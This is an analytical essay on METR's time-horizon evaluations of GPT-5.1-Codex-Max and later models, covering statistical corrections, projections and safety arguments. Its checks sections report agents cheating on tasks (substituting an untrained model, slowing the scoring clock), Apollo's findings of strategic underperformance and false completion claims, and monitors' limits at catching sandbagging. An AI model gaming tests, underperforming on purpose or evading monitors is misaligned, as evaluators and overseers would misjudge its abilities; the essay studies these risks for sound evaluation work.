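Errors in METR's estimates of task length don't cancel out among the longest tasks. A task rated at 20 hours might really be a 10-hour task that was given to a slow person or estimated too high, or a 40-hour task that was given to a fast person or estimated too low. The first is more likely because METR has more 10-hour tasks than 40-hour ones, and it rates none above 30 hours. The longest ratings therefore tend to be too high, which makes a strong model that passes these tasks look more capable than it is. The 80% horizon tends to be too low instead, because when METR rates a hard task as much shorter than it is, a model that fails it appears to have failed an easy task.

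In its March post, METR tried two ways of estimating how much errors in task lengths affect its results. The simpler one was to cap all task lengths at eight hours, because METR believed that at least several tasks really are that long. This lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%. Some horizons were still above eight hours, which METR takes as a sign that wild overestimates of the longest tasks didn't cause the long horizons.

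The other method, SIMEX (short for "simulate and extrapolate"), works backwards. METR can't take the noise out of its task lengths, but it can put more in and see what happens. It made 200 altered copies of the data at each of several noise levels, multiplying the task lengths by random factors based on the errors it had measured, and refitted the curve to every copy. It then assumed that the horizon grows exponentially with the added noise:

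horizon with added noise = measured horizon × e^(*bλ*)

Here *λ* is the amount of added noise, where 1 means an amount equal to the noise already in the data, and *b* is the growth rate that best fits the altered copies. In theory, setting *λ* to −1 removes the existing noise. For Opus 4.6, this gave a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes, 36% below the published figure.

That figure depends on extrapolating a trend beyond METR's data. In simulations where METR added about as much noise as it thinks is already in the task lengths, the horizon sometimes didn't change and sometimes rose by 150%. Overall, METR guesses that this noise inflates the 50% horizons of the strongest models and that correcting for it might lower them by about 30%, but it can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The 80% horizons should perhaps be 20% higher, with anything from 0 to 50% plausible.

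Correcting for noisy task lengths made no substantial difference to the 50% horizon for models before Opus 4.5, including GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. For Opus 4.6, the correction also brought the competing curves closer together. Four of them then gave horizons between 6 hours 49 minutes and 7 hours 51 minutes, so the noisy lengths probably caused some of the disagreement between curves.

Other choices about human times would raise the horizons. The ErnestScribbler reanalysis found that counting failed human attempts does so. According to METR, using the arithmetic mean of the successful times instead of the geometric mean would make the averages about 25% longer. METR's March comparison tended to give lower 50% horizons partly because it didn't include alternatives that count failed human attempts.

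### Public and private tasks

METR has published the instructions and solutions for 34 of the 228 tasks in TH1.1, including all five that remain from RE-Bench. It asks developers not to train on them, but they might have ended up in a model's training data anyway. METR therefore recalculated the horizons using only the private tasks. Most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, some up and some down. Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

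Almost all of that drop came from RE-Bench. Opus 4.5 had failed every attempt at one of its tasks, and Opus 4.6 passed every attempt. The success rate rose from 25% to 100% on another task, and from 50% to 100% on the one with the shuffled embeddings. These jumps look suspicious, but Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR's simple checks found no sign that the model had memorised them. Opus 4.6 also did very well on other tasks that involve optimising something, which is what RE-Bench mostly tests. METR suspects that the scores are genuine and that the drop shows how much a handful of tasks can matter.

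If METR is right, the bootstrap already accounts for this, because some of its rounds leave out most of RE-Bench. But it wouldn't account for contamination. If a model had memorised the public tasks, its inflated scores would be in the data METR resamples in every round, and the whole interval would shift upwards.

These adjustments can also add up. Using only private tasks and applying the SIMEX correction lowers Opus 4.6's horizon from the published 12 hours to 5 hours 20 minutes. METR finds that reasonable analysis choices generally keep the estimate inside the confidence interval, but the interval is very wide. METR considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than any choice in the analysis.

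### Which end of the interval a low-risk claim depends on

To argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, METR has to show that the model's horizon isn't above some level, so the important figure is the upper end of the confidence interval. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR judged that even a 20-hour horizon would be below what a catastrophe through AI research automation or rogue replication would require. The model's estimated horizon was about a seventh of that, and the upper end of the interval, 5 hours 50 minutes, was less than a third. The gap between the upper end and 20 hours had to cover six months of further progress and any errors that the interval leaves out.

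METR published its TH1 estimate for Opus 4.5 only a month later. The estimate was still under five hours, but the upper end of its confidence interval was above 20 hours, even without allowing for growth. METR couldn't have based the same low-risk claim on that interval alone. The interval meant that METR could no longer use TH1 to rule out a horizon that long, but it wasn't evidence that Opus 4.5 was dangerous. On TH1.1, the upper end fell back to about 12 hours, which made a similar claim possible again, though with much less room for growth than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had.

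Most of the corrections in the March post would strengthen METR's claim because they lower the 50% horizon. Counting the failed human attempts would raise the horizon and weaken the claim, but not by enough to matter for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Even if the upper end of that model's interval rose by 47%, the largest increase in the ErnestScribbler reanalysis, it would be about 8 hours 35 minutes.

METR also argued that agents would be too unreliable to do the damage. It expected the 80% horizon to remain about four times shorter than the 50% horizon unless robustness improved significantly, so agents would still fail more than a fifth of the time on day-long tasks. The same corrections mostly weaken this argument, because they raise the 80% horizon. With the shared slope, the gap between Opus 4.6's two horizons shrinks from a factor of about ten to about five. An agent with this steeper curve would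 succeed less often at very long projects, but it would make fewer mistakes on the shorter jobs it can already do and would need less human checking.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the difference is small in absolute terms. METR estimated its 80% horizon at about 30 minutes, with an interval from 9 to 80 minutes, and double that estimate would still be far short of a working day. Some of the adjustments also don't raise this horizon. For example, many recent models are somewhat less reliable on the private tasks alone than on the full suite.

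## Checking that the model was not underestimated

An agent may fail a task because it lacks the ability, but also because the task is broken, the software around the model is poor, or the model did not try. METR's safety claim was an upper bound on what GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and its near successors could do, and an upper bound fails if the model can do more than it showed. METR therefore spent much of the evaluation looking for reasons why its time horizon estimate of 2 hours 42 minutes might be far too low.

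In these checks, METR deliberately looked for errors that hid the model's ability and mostly ignored those that exaggerated it. The higher horizons below show how far the estimate rises when METR gives the model the benefit of the doubt, so they aren't better estimates than the original.

### Broken tasks

METR staff read many failed attempts by an earlier checkpoint, a version of the model that OpenAI had saved before the final one. Some failures seemed genuine, but others seemed spurious because the task assumed a tool the agent didn't have or the instructions were ambiguous. METR identified seven problem tasks and recalculated the horizon without them, which raised it by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes.

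GPT-5's time horizon rose by about the same percentage when METR removed the same faulty tasks. The faults had made both models look somewhat less capable than they were, but hadn't hidden a jump in ability from one to the other.

METR calls this procedure highly biased because it inspected only failures. A scoring program can also accept a wrong answer, and removing tasks with that fault would lower the horizon. But METR also expected that it had missed other spurious failures. GPT-5's horizon rose 55% when METR revised the task suite in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), which fits that expectation, though the new tasks may account for much of the rise.

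### Cheating

When an agent passes a task by exploiting a flaw in the test or by breaking the rules, METR counts the attempt as a failure. This could underestimate the agent, because it might have been able to solve the task without cheating.

METR used a monitor based on GPT-5 to read 385 attempts at HCAST and RE-Bench tasks. The monitor flagged 27 as possible cheating, and METR's reviewers confirmed 14, or about 4% of the attempts. Counting those 14 as successes gives a horizon of about 3 hours 50 minutes and raises the upper end of the confidence interval from about 6 hours to 10.

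METR considered the 14 cases unambiguous. An example from another evaluation shows why such a pass deserves no credit. METR's *MALT* (2025), a collection of 10,919 agent transcripts with labels for cheating and other suspect behaviour, includes a task in which an agent must make a training script run faster. The agent skipped the training and put the original model where the trained one should have been. We can't tell from this whether it could have sped up the script.

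The monitor probably missed some cheating too. It had caught 95% of known cases by other models, but MALT describes a different monitor that missed an agent slowing the clock used by the scoring program, which made the agent's code appear to run 1,000 times faster. Missed cheating makes the measured horizon too long, which is an error on the safe side when the claim is that risk is low.

METR also combined the two adjustments, counting every successful cheat as a success and removing the seven problem tasks. The horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes, with an interval from 2 to 17.4 hours. METR wrote that this "still seems far from concerning".

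That is a fair description of the model METR tested, but it is less clearly true of the models METR expected within six months, because the projection multiplies the measured horizon. METR's upper estimate for April 2026 was 13 hours 25 minutes, and the last column below scales it in proportion to each adjusted horizon. The scaling is rough and isn't METR's, and it ignores any change in the growth rate or in the width of the interval.

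| Calculation | 50% horizon | Upper projection, scaled |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min | 13 h 25 min |
| Without the 7 problem tasks | 3 h 28 min | about 17 h |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min | about 19 h |
| Both adjustments | about 5 h 15 min | about 26 h |

The projection stays under METR's 20-hour limit with either adjustment alone but exceeds it with both. METR's conclusion was therefore less robust than its remark suggests, and it depended partly on the reviewers having judged 14 attempts correctly. I see no reason to doubt them here, though the same check failed for GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026.

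### Token budget and scaffold

An agent may also fail because it runs out of tokens. To check this, METR recalculated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon at every smaller token budget, counting any attempt the agent hadn't finished within that budget as a failure. The horizon rose little after the first 5 million tokens, so running out of tokens is unlikely to explain the agent's failures.

The choice of scaffold was harder to settle. OpenAI had trained the model for compaction, which lets it keep working when its context window (the text it can hold at one time) fills up. An evaluation without compaction might miss the model's main new feature. METR tried OpenAI's Codex scaffold and a simple scaffold with automatic compaction. Both appeared to do worse than METR's usual scaffold. Codex did much worse, giving the model an estimated horizon of less than an hour. METR suspected that Codex suits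 a different way of working than its tasks require, and it had spent much less time refining the compaction scaffold than its usual one.

For technical reasons, METR couldn't run these scaffolds on exactly the same tasks as the main test. It was also short of time. On 12 November, OpenAI warned METR that a bug might have affected the final checkpoint and said it should ideally repeat its tests. METR sent OpenAI a draft report two days later.

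Other testers' results leave some doubt about whether METR made full use of compaction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025), the safety document published with the model, acknowledges that METR may not have. In OpenAI's own cybersecurity tests, the model could use up to ten context windows and did significantly better than earlier models, and OpenAI attributed much of the improvement to compaction. The security firm Irregular had little time to experiment with compaction and found the model similar to GPT-5 or slightly weaker. The model solved 9 of Irregular's 17 medium challenges and none of the 6 hard ones, while GPT-5 had solved 11 and 1. OpenAI and Irregular used different tests, so compaction may not explain the contrast, but outside testers could have missed some of the model's ability by not making full use of compaction. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception,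 turned compaction on for its longer tasks and found a slight improvement overall but worse results in some settings.

METR's scaffold has also drawn outside criticism. *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, a LessWrong forum post, argues that the scaffold is almost certainly worse than Claude Code and Codex, and that much of the recent progress in practical use came from such products. If so, METR's horizons would leave out part of that progress.

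*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (METR, 2026) makes a more careful comparison. Opus 4.5 ran in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold, a simple loop that takes one action at a time. GPT-5 ran in Codex and in METR's Triframe scaffold, which proposes and rates several actions at each step. Neither product did significantly better than METR's scaffold. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of bootstrap samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%.

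The transcripts suggest this is because developers built these products for people who check in on the agent, whereas METR's agents work alone. For example, GPT-5 in Codex often finished by offering further help, even though there was no user. The researcher also tested whether Claude Code needed more tokens, but raising Opus 4.5's budget from 8 million to 32 million tokens barely changed its time horizon.

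This comparison answers the general objection fairly well, but it used ordinary GPT-5 rather than a model OpenAI had trained for Codex. The researcher thought such a model might be much better at using Codex, though probably not enough to more than double the horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was trained for Codex, and the only direct evidence about it is METR's imperfect test from November.

### How high the suite could measure

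A task suite can also lead to underestimates of ability if it has too few tasks left that a better model could pass and a worse one would fail. By November 2025, the strongest models failed relatively few of METR's tasks. If all the tasks they failed had been broken, no model could have scored much higher, however capable it was.

METR tested for this by calculating the time horizon of a hypothetical composite agent. For each task, METR took the results of whichever real agent had done best, then fitted the usual curve to those results. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, or 15 hours 35 minutes without the seven problem tasks. Existing agents had together passed enough long tasks to produce a horizon several times longer than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's 2 hours 42 minutes, so that model had fallen short on tasks that some other agent could apparently do.

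The composite is much stronger than any agent METR could build from the same models, because METR picks the best result on each task after seeing them all. Suppose ten agents each try a task once, with an independent 30% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 97%, so the composite will almost certainly get full marks on a task that every real agent usually fails. Some of the best results may also come from cheating on tasks that may be impossible to pass honestly. METR doubted that anyone could combine the agents into one that came close to the composite's performance with a single attempt per task.

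Because of the upward bias, the suite's real ceiling could be below 10 hours. It would have to be far lower to have limited the score of a model that scored under three hours. But even the inflated figures are below 20 hours, the level METR used in its safety argument. METR could use the suite to show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was well below that level, but had no evidence that the suite could measure a model that had reached 20 hours.

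The margin disappeared within a month, when METR could no longer use the suite to rule out a 20-hour horizon for Opus 4.5. In *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, METR said it would still be surprised by a horizon that long, but it based this on staff experience with the model and on the model's performance on particular tasks and other benchmarks.

### Two projects scored by hand

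To get more direct evidence about very long tasks, METR gave the model two software projects. METR estimated that each would take a skilled programmer more than 20 hours. One was a program that tells people when and where to stargaze, and the other was a text-based adventure game written to a specification. METR's staff judged the results.

The final model attempted each project twice, and an early checkpoint attempted each three times. All ten attempts failed, as GPT-5's had, though one at the stargazing program partly succeeded and got notably further than GPT-5 had.

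These results are useful because they don't depend on a fitted curve, but ten attempts are too few to establish much. An agent with a 45% chance of completing a project would fail five times in a row about once in twenty. The curve in the main evaluation implied a success rate of roughly 16% on 20-hour tasks, which would produce ten straight failures about one time in six. The failures are therefore consistent with the main estimate but are only a weak test of it. They are stronger evidence that METR had not missed a very large jump in ability, since a model that could reliably do 20-hour projects should have finished at least one.

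### Deliberate underperformance

All of these checks depend on the model having tried to do well. METR thought GPT-5.1-Codex-Max could easily recognise a METR task as a test, so the model might in principle have done badly on purpose. METR used a GPT-5-based monitor and human reviewers to look for signs of this in the model's written reasoning.

The sample was 81 transcripts from two checkpoints. Only 31 came from METR's own capability tasks, all from RE-Bench. Another 30 came from fictional scenarios that gave the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, leak information or let a person die, and it never took the harmful action. The other 20 came from tests of how models reason about undermining oversight. The monitor flagged seven transcripts, and METR's reviewers judged all seven false alarms. They found no sign that the model had considered hiding its abilities.

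METR called this evidence weak and said it wasn't as confident as it would like to be. The monitor had previously caught 79% of artificial examples, but real cases might look quite different. In MALT, METR had no natural examples of serious deliberate underperformance to test its monitors on, and it warned that transcript review should probably not be relied on to catch such behaviour. A model that underperforms skilfully may look much like a weaker model making honest mistakes.

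METR gave more weight to how well its results agreed with other evidence. The model's time horizon was on trend, matched what OpenAI expected from the growth in training, and was consistent with other benchmarks and staff impressions. To mislead METR by a large amount, the model would have had to underperform consistently across several kinds of evidence. METR also argued that the model was too unreliable for sophisticated sabotage. This argument would be circular if it relied on the model's own results, since a model that hid its abilities would look unreliable. METR said it relied mainly on projections from earlier models, which GPT-5.1-Codex-Max couldn't have influenced.

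Apollo's findings were slightly less reassuring. OpenAI's system card reports that Apollo found deception at rates broadly similar to GPT-5's, but that on some tasks the model more often underperformed strategically or falsely claimed to have finished. Apollo thought this might reflect a greater tendency to game its tests, and concluded that the model was probably not capable of catastrophic harm through scheming. By early 2026, METR was treating the problem as a growing one. Its *Progress Report* (2026) says that AI systems typically know when someone is testing them, and that capable models may moderate their performance in response.

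### What METR took on OpenAI's word

Some facts about the model were available only inside OpenAI, so METR sent OpenAI a checklist of questions on 5 November. Five days later it received answers to the most critical ones. METR didn't verify the answers and assumed for its assessment that they were true. The table summarizes each answer and shows which part of METR's reasoning would be weaker if that answer were false.

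| OpenAI's assurance | What fails if it is false |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had not artificially suppressed the relevant capabilities. | The measured horizon, because METR would have tested a weakened model |
| OpenAI had put no direct training pressure on the model to hide misaligned reasoning. | The transcript review, because clean reasoning would mean little |
| The measured capabilities fitted the trend expected from the growth in effective training compute (computing power, adjusted for better methods). | The claim of an on-trend improvement, and with it the case against a jump in the ability to deceive testers |
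| OpenAI had no particular reason to think the reasoning was harder to monitor than METR would assume. | The transcript review |
| OpenAI knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's core results. | The agreement between METR's results and OpenAI's internal evidence |
| OpenAI had shared any technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. | The conclusion that a better scaffold wouldn't change the verdict |
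| OpenAI did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it handle security-critical functions without some human oversight. | The claim that the model had no unexpectedly easy way to tamper with evidence or weaken security |
| OpenAI shared confidential information bearing on METR's assumptions about future growth. | METR's confidence in the 20-hour upper bound |

The first assurance matters most. If OpenAI had suppressed the model's abilities, the horizon, the token check and the ten failed attempts at the two long projects would all understate what the model can do, so their agreement would not support METR's estimate. A false answer about internal tools would matter less. METR's counts of broken tasks and cheating would still be valid, but the horizon might be too low by an unknown factor.

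Even honest answers could leave gaps. OpenAI vouched only for what it knew, and its assurance did not cover a technique that improved performance substantially but not "drastically". Readers are least able to judge the last assurance, because OpenAI's information about future growth, which METR used to support the 20-hour bound, remains confidential.

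## Projecting the trend six months ahead

METR measured the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, but it was judging the risk of models that OpenAI might build over the following six months. It therefore needed an upper bound, a time horizon that those models would be very unlikely to exceed if progress continued roughly as before.

### The calculation

METR combined two uncertain numbers, the model's horizon and the rate at which horizons grow.

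1. METR resampled its data with the hierarchical bootstrap. From each reshuffled version it estimated both the growth rate of OpenAI's models over the past years and the horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.
2. It projected that horizon forward at that growth rate. It started the projection 60 days before the model's release, because OpenAI might already have been using equally capable models internally by then.
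3. For each future date, it took the 97.5th percentile of the projections, a value that only one in forty of them exceeded.

Each projection can be written as

*H* = *h* × 2^((*d* + 60)/*D*)

where *h* is the model's estimated horizon, *D* is the doubling time in days, and *d* is the number of days since the release.

METR had good reason to estimate *h* and *D* from the same sample, because an upper bound has to allow for errors in both occurring together. If a sample happens to leave out most of the long tasks that recent models fail, the estimated horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max will be too long, and the trend leading up to it will probably be too steep as well.

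The 60-day head start raises every projection by about 22% if horizons double every seven months, and by about 41% if they double every four months. METR chose the 60 days before OpenAI told it anything about this.

The result was a horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR called this a "within-model" worst case, meaning it covers uncertainty about the numbers in the formula but not the chance that the formula is wrong. METR thought most other ways of extrapolating would also give an upper bound below 20 hours. It used 20 hours as its ceiling because it judged even that level too low for either of its threat models.

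If "April" means the middle of the month, the projection stops five months after the report, one month short of the six-month period. Another month of growth at the pace of recent years would raise the projected time horizon to about 16 or 17 hours, using up part of the margin between the two figures.

METR also had confidential information from OpenAI about its assumptions, which it says let it make "a more confident determination" that the 20-hour ceiling was justified. METR couldn't have tested the ceiling on its own tasks, since even its composite of the best agents had scored only 10 to 15 hours.

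### How much the inputs matter

The table below, which isn't METR's, applies the formula to other inputs. It uses METR's estimate for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and the two ends of its confidence interval. It covers 211 days, which is the 60-day head start plus the 151 days from 19 November to 19 April.

| Horizon in November 2025 | Doubling every 7 months | Every 4 months | Every 89 days |
|---|---|---|---|
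| 75 minutes (lower end) | 2.5 h | 4.2 h | 6.5 h |
| 162 minutes (estimate) | 5.4 h | 9.0 h | 14.0 h |
| 350 minutes (upper end) | 11.6 h | 19.4 h | 30.2 h |

METR couldn't have used the last column in November because it didn't publish the 89-day figure until two months later. That figure is for the revised task suite and the best models of all developers, whereas METR's projection used only the growth of OpenAI's models.

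Over such a short period, the starting point matters more than the growth rate. Moving from the lower to the upper end of the starting point's interval multiplies the result by 4.7, while shortening the doubling time from seven months to four multiplies it by 1.7. This is awkward for METR because the November projection started from the horizon of one particular model, which is the less reliable number. METR's post on the measure's limitations, written by one of the horizon paper's main authors, says the paper's most important results were the slope of the long-run trend and the date it implied for a one-month horizon (2030), not the exact horizon of any particular model.

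If the model's true horizon was 162 minutes, the horizon would have to double every 91 days to reach 13 hours 25 minutes, or every 73 days to reach 20 hours. If it was 350 minutes, the doubling times would be 176 and 119 days. So if METR's estimate was about right, growth had to be faster than any trend METR has published to break the ceiling. If the true horizon was near the top of the interval, a doubling time just under four months was enough.

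### Which trend to extend

METR's original trend had a doubling time of seven months, but several of its measurements suggest that progress sped up around 2024. *Time Horizon 1.1*, in which METR revised its task suite, gives doubling times for three periods, with 95% intervals for some of them:

| Models released | TH1 | TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | 196 days (162–223) | about 196 days, with TH1 values for models before 2023 |
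| 2023 onwards | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 onwards | 109 days | 89 days |

The speed-up was already known by November. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) had estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every four months since 2024. It had also found doubling times of two to six months on benchmarks in mathematics, science questions and other programming tasks. The horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max fell between the seven-month and four-month trends, within the 95% interval of both.

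The speed of the recent trend is uncertain, partly because METR timed people on so few of its longest tasks. If METR rates those tasks at twice their true length, it credits the newest models with one doubling too many. That would be one of about thirteen doublings between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which hardly changes the long-run trend, but one of only six or seven between the GPT-4 of late 2023 and Opus 4.5. Tom Cunningham of METR raised this problem, and METR accepts that it could be misjudging how much progress accelerated in 2025.

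*METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, treats the acceleration as real and estimates the recent doubling time at about three and a half months, or roughly a tenfold increase each year. It cites as support the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score and also began to rise about twice as fast in early 2024. But the post predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027. It argues that developers had been rapidly expanding reinforcement learning, in which a model is rewarded for completing tasks, from a small share of their computing budgets. Once that share is large, reinforcement learning can't keep growing faster than the budget itself. The post also says that AI systems might start to speed up research, which would steepen the trend instead.

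OpenAI's recent models give some reason to think METR's projection was cautious. On TH1, the horizon rose from 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 to 162 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November. That 72% increase in seven months is a little slower than even the original trend.

### From "incremental development" to calendar time

METR's August forecast for GPT-5 covered only "incremental" gains, which meant an increase in TH1 by a factor of up to about 1.5. METR recognised that this was circular, because the forecast limited future models' capability by assuming a limit. It decided to define later forecasts by what goes into development, such as growth in computing power or calendar time, which anyone can check.

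The new version still has an exception for unusual algorithmic breakthroughs and especially large increases in computing power. If a 20-hour model had appeared in February 2026, METR could have attributed it to a breakthrough and treated it as outside this forecast too. To avoid this, METR would have to say in advance what counts as a breakthrough, or learn of one from the developer before seeing the model's score. METR hoped to do something like the latter in future assessments, by basing them on developers' plans and setting up ways to catch trend breaks early, but in November it assumed there wouldn't be a trend break.

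### Whether the trend can be trusted for six months

METR's trend covered more than six years, but METR had been making forecasts from it only since March 2025. Over the first nine months, horizons grew faster than the headline seven-month doubling time predicted. In January 2026 METR noted that they had grown about sixfold since the paper appeared. A seven-month doubling time predicts a factor of 2.4 over nine months, and a four-month doubling time predicts 4.8. Much of the excess comes from Opus 4.5, whose horizon was very uncertain, so this doesn't prove that the trend broke, but it does show that the seven-month trend alone would have been a poor basis for an upper bound.

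Over six months, though, a change in the growth rate causes only a limited error in the forecast. If METR had assumed a seven-month doubling time and the true figure had been 109 days, its forecast would have been too low by a factor of 1.8. A sudden jump in the time horizon could cause a larger error. Starting from 162 minutes with a four-month doubling time, the horizon would have reached 20 hours by April only if a jump had multiplied it by about 2.2 on top of the expected growth.

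METR's page of current measurements explains why METR uses an exponential curve. An exponential fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no sign of growth slowing, and because with data from only the early part of such a curve, small differences in the data would produce wildly different estimates of the level at which growth stops.

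A Bayesian reanalysis posted on the LessWrong forum in February 2026 reached a less reassuring conclusion. (Bayesian methods start from stated assumptions and update them with data.) METR fits a success curve to each model and then draws a trend through the resulting horizons. The reanalysis estimated the curves and the trend together, and allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It found that a task one standard deviation harder than average for its length was as hard as a typical task 4.7 times as long.

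The author then tried four growth curves: METR's exponential, two that allowed growth to speed up, and one that levelled off. All four fitted the TH1.1 data about equally well, with nearly identical errors in their predicted success rates, but their forecasts differed widely. The curve that levelled off almost never reached a one-month horizon, while the others all reached it eventually. Which forecast to believe therefore depended mostly on prior assumptions.

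A METR researcher objected that the data go back to 2019 and that the alternatives probably wouldn't fit the earlier years well. The author refitted all four curves with the older models included, and they still fit about equally well. But adding the older models revealed a kink in the data that none of the smooth curves fit well.

This is a serious problem for anyone predicting when AI systems will be able to do a year's work. In a forecasting model by the AI Futures group, which METR cites as an example, changing one assumption about how quickly doublings get easier can move the predicted arrival of an automated programmer from 2028 to 2050. The problem matters much less for a six-month forecast, because curves that fit the recent past equally well have little time to diverge. Suppose horizons double in four months and each further doubling takes a tenth less time than the last. After 211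 days, a horizon that started at 162 minutes would be about 9.5 hours, compared with 9.0 hours under steady doubling.

### The dispute over 80% horizons

METR's November argument also relied on the 80% horizon staying at about a quarter of the 50% horizon, which would be about five hours at the 20-hour ceiling. The Bayesian reanalysis claimed that METR's 80% horizons were far too long.

The claim depends on what an 80% chance refers to. The reanalysis used "typical" horizon for the task length at which a model succeeds four times in five on a task of average difficulty for its length. The "marginal" horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times in five on a task of that length picked at random. The marginal horizon is shorter because some tasks are much harder than average, and these lower the success rate more than the easy ones raise it. The two definitions agree at 50%, but at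 80% they differed by about a factor of ten in the reanalysis. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the typical horizon was 21 minutes and the marginal one 0.8 minutes. METR's own figure was about 15 minutes, which looked like a typical horizon, although a user with an arbitrary task would care about the marginal one.

The METR researcher answered that the standard method is closer to the marginal definition. METR fits its curve to the results on all tasks, hard and easy, so the spread in difficulty already makes the curve flatter. The reanalysis's author accepted that it was wrong to describe METR's figure as typical.

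Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, had built a similar Bayesian model. He had also used the marginal definition and agreed it was the right one, but his 80% horizons for the strongest recent models were about twice METR's, while the reanalysis had found much shorter ones. He suspected the difference came from tasks whose lengths METR had only estimated. If METR rates a four-hour task at one hour, the reanalysis treats it as an unusually hard one-hour task. Barry kept tasks with timed human attempts separate from those with estimated lengths, so fewer rating errors counted as differences in difficulty.

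The claim that METR overstated 80% horizons tenfold therefore looks weak. Barry's result is less reassuring for METR's argument. If the true 80% horizons are twice as long as METR estimated, an agent at the 20-hour ceiling could complete ten-hour tasks 80% of the time. METR had expected such an agent to fail at day-long tasks more than 20% of the time.

### What METR had measured by spring 2026

METR re-measured GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on the revised suite in February 2026 and got a time horizon of 3 hours 57 minutes, 46% more than in November. Comparisons with later models have to use the February figure, since METR tested those models on the same suite.

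| Model | Release | 50% horizon, TH1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 3 h 57 min |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 6 h 34 min |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 6 h 30 min |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 5 h 42 min |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 11 h 59 min |

OpenAI's models stayed well below the projection. Their horizons were under the unadjusted bound of 13 hours 25 minutes, and raising that bound by the same 46% to allow for the new suite would put it at nearly 20 hours. This adjustment is rough, because the change of suite moved some models' horizons much more than others'. These are released models, so the head start can be left out. Without it, doubling every seven months from 3 hours 57 minutes gives about 6.5 hours by mid-April. GPT-5.2 had already reached that in December, and the next two models did not improve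 on its horizon.

The apparent decline in time horizon with GPT-5.4 may not be real, because the figures for the three earlier OpenAI models appear to predate the March correction, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) explains the correction.

Cheating further complicates the result for GPT-5.4. Smith reports in *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code* that the model's horizon would have been about 13 hours if METR had counted successful cheating as success. This news item deserves little weight because it is AI-generated and misdescribes what a time horizon is, although its figure under standard scoring, 5.7 hours, matches METR's. Even 13 hours would be within the adjusted bound, but counting the cheating would have added about 7 hours, compared with about one hour for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

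The horizons of Anthropic's models grew much faster. Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, which had come out about three months earlier, whereas doubling every four months would have meant a rise of about 70%. It is hard to say how much of this growth was real. In a reply to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR's side agreed that the true horizon of Opus 4.6 was beyond what the suite could measure accurately. Commenters on *METR Time Horizons* pointed out that the model's 80% horizon showed no such jump and lay close to a straight line through those of o3 and GPT-5.2. The 80% horizons were 24 minutes for o3, 55 for GPT-5.2 and 70 for Opus 4.6, a doubling roughly every six or seven months.

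METR's conclusion covered only OpenAI's models, so Anthropic's results don't contradict it. But they show that one developer's trend is a poor guide to the others'. On 8 May 2026, within six months of the November report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR listed Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. If the report had been a forecast for the whole industry, the margin below 20 hours would have been much smaller than the OpenAI figures suggest.

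Even for OpenAI, measurements of released models are only a partial check, because the 60-day head start was meant to cover models the company had not yet released. GPT-5.6 Sol may be an example. METR published its evaluation on 26 June 2026 and estimated a horizon of about 11 hours, although its check for cheating had failed for this model. If OpenAI had been using the model internally for 60 days by then, it had a model of that strength in late April, when the longest published horizon for any of its public models was about six and a half hours.

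## From hours to danger: how a horizon is compared with a risk threshold

METR still had to argue that an agent with a time horizon at the 20-hour ceiling was unlikely to bring about AI research automation or rogue replication. It based this argument on what such an agent would still fail at and how earlier agents had performed in real use.

The argument in METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max has four premises:

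- Agents at the ceiling would fail at least half of the tasks that take a person more than 20 hours, and more than a fifth of day-long tasks.
- Agents do worse in real settings than on benchmarks, so the horizon overstates what they can do.
- To make researchers ten times as fast, agents would have to do nearly all of the engineering with very little human oversight.
- To replicate on their own, agents would have to carry out complex operations reliably while people tried to stop them.

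METR concluded that a tenfold speed-up was unlikely and rogue replication very unlikely. It rated the overall risk of takeover from OpenAI's on-trend agents over the next six months as "very low".

### What a 20-hour agent would still fail at

METR gave five examples of tasks that take an expert programmer more than 20 hours. Three are rebuilding a Flash video game by interacting with it, running a language model on servers so that it keeps working when hardware fails, and writing an efficient program that plays ultimate tic-tac-toe (nine small boards that form one large board) perfectly. The other two are the stargazing program and the text adventure that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had failed to complete.

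The video game and server tasks were hypothetical, and the other three were only at various stages of implementation. METR acknowledged that its descriptions were loose and that some versions of these tasks might take less than 20 hours. The list shows roughly how large such tasks are, but METR had few tasks of this length to test its prediction on.

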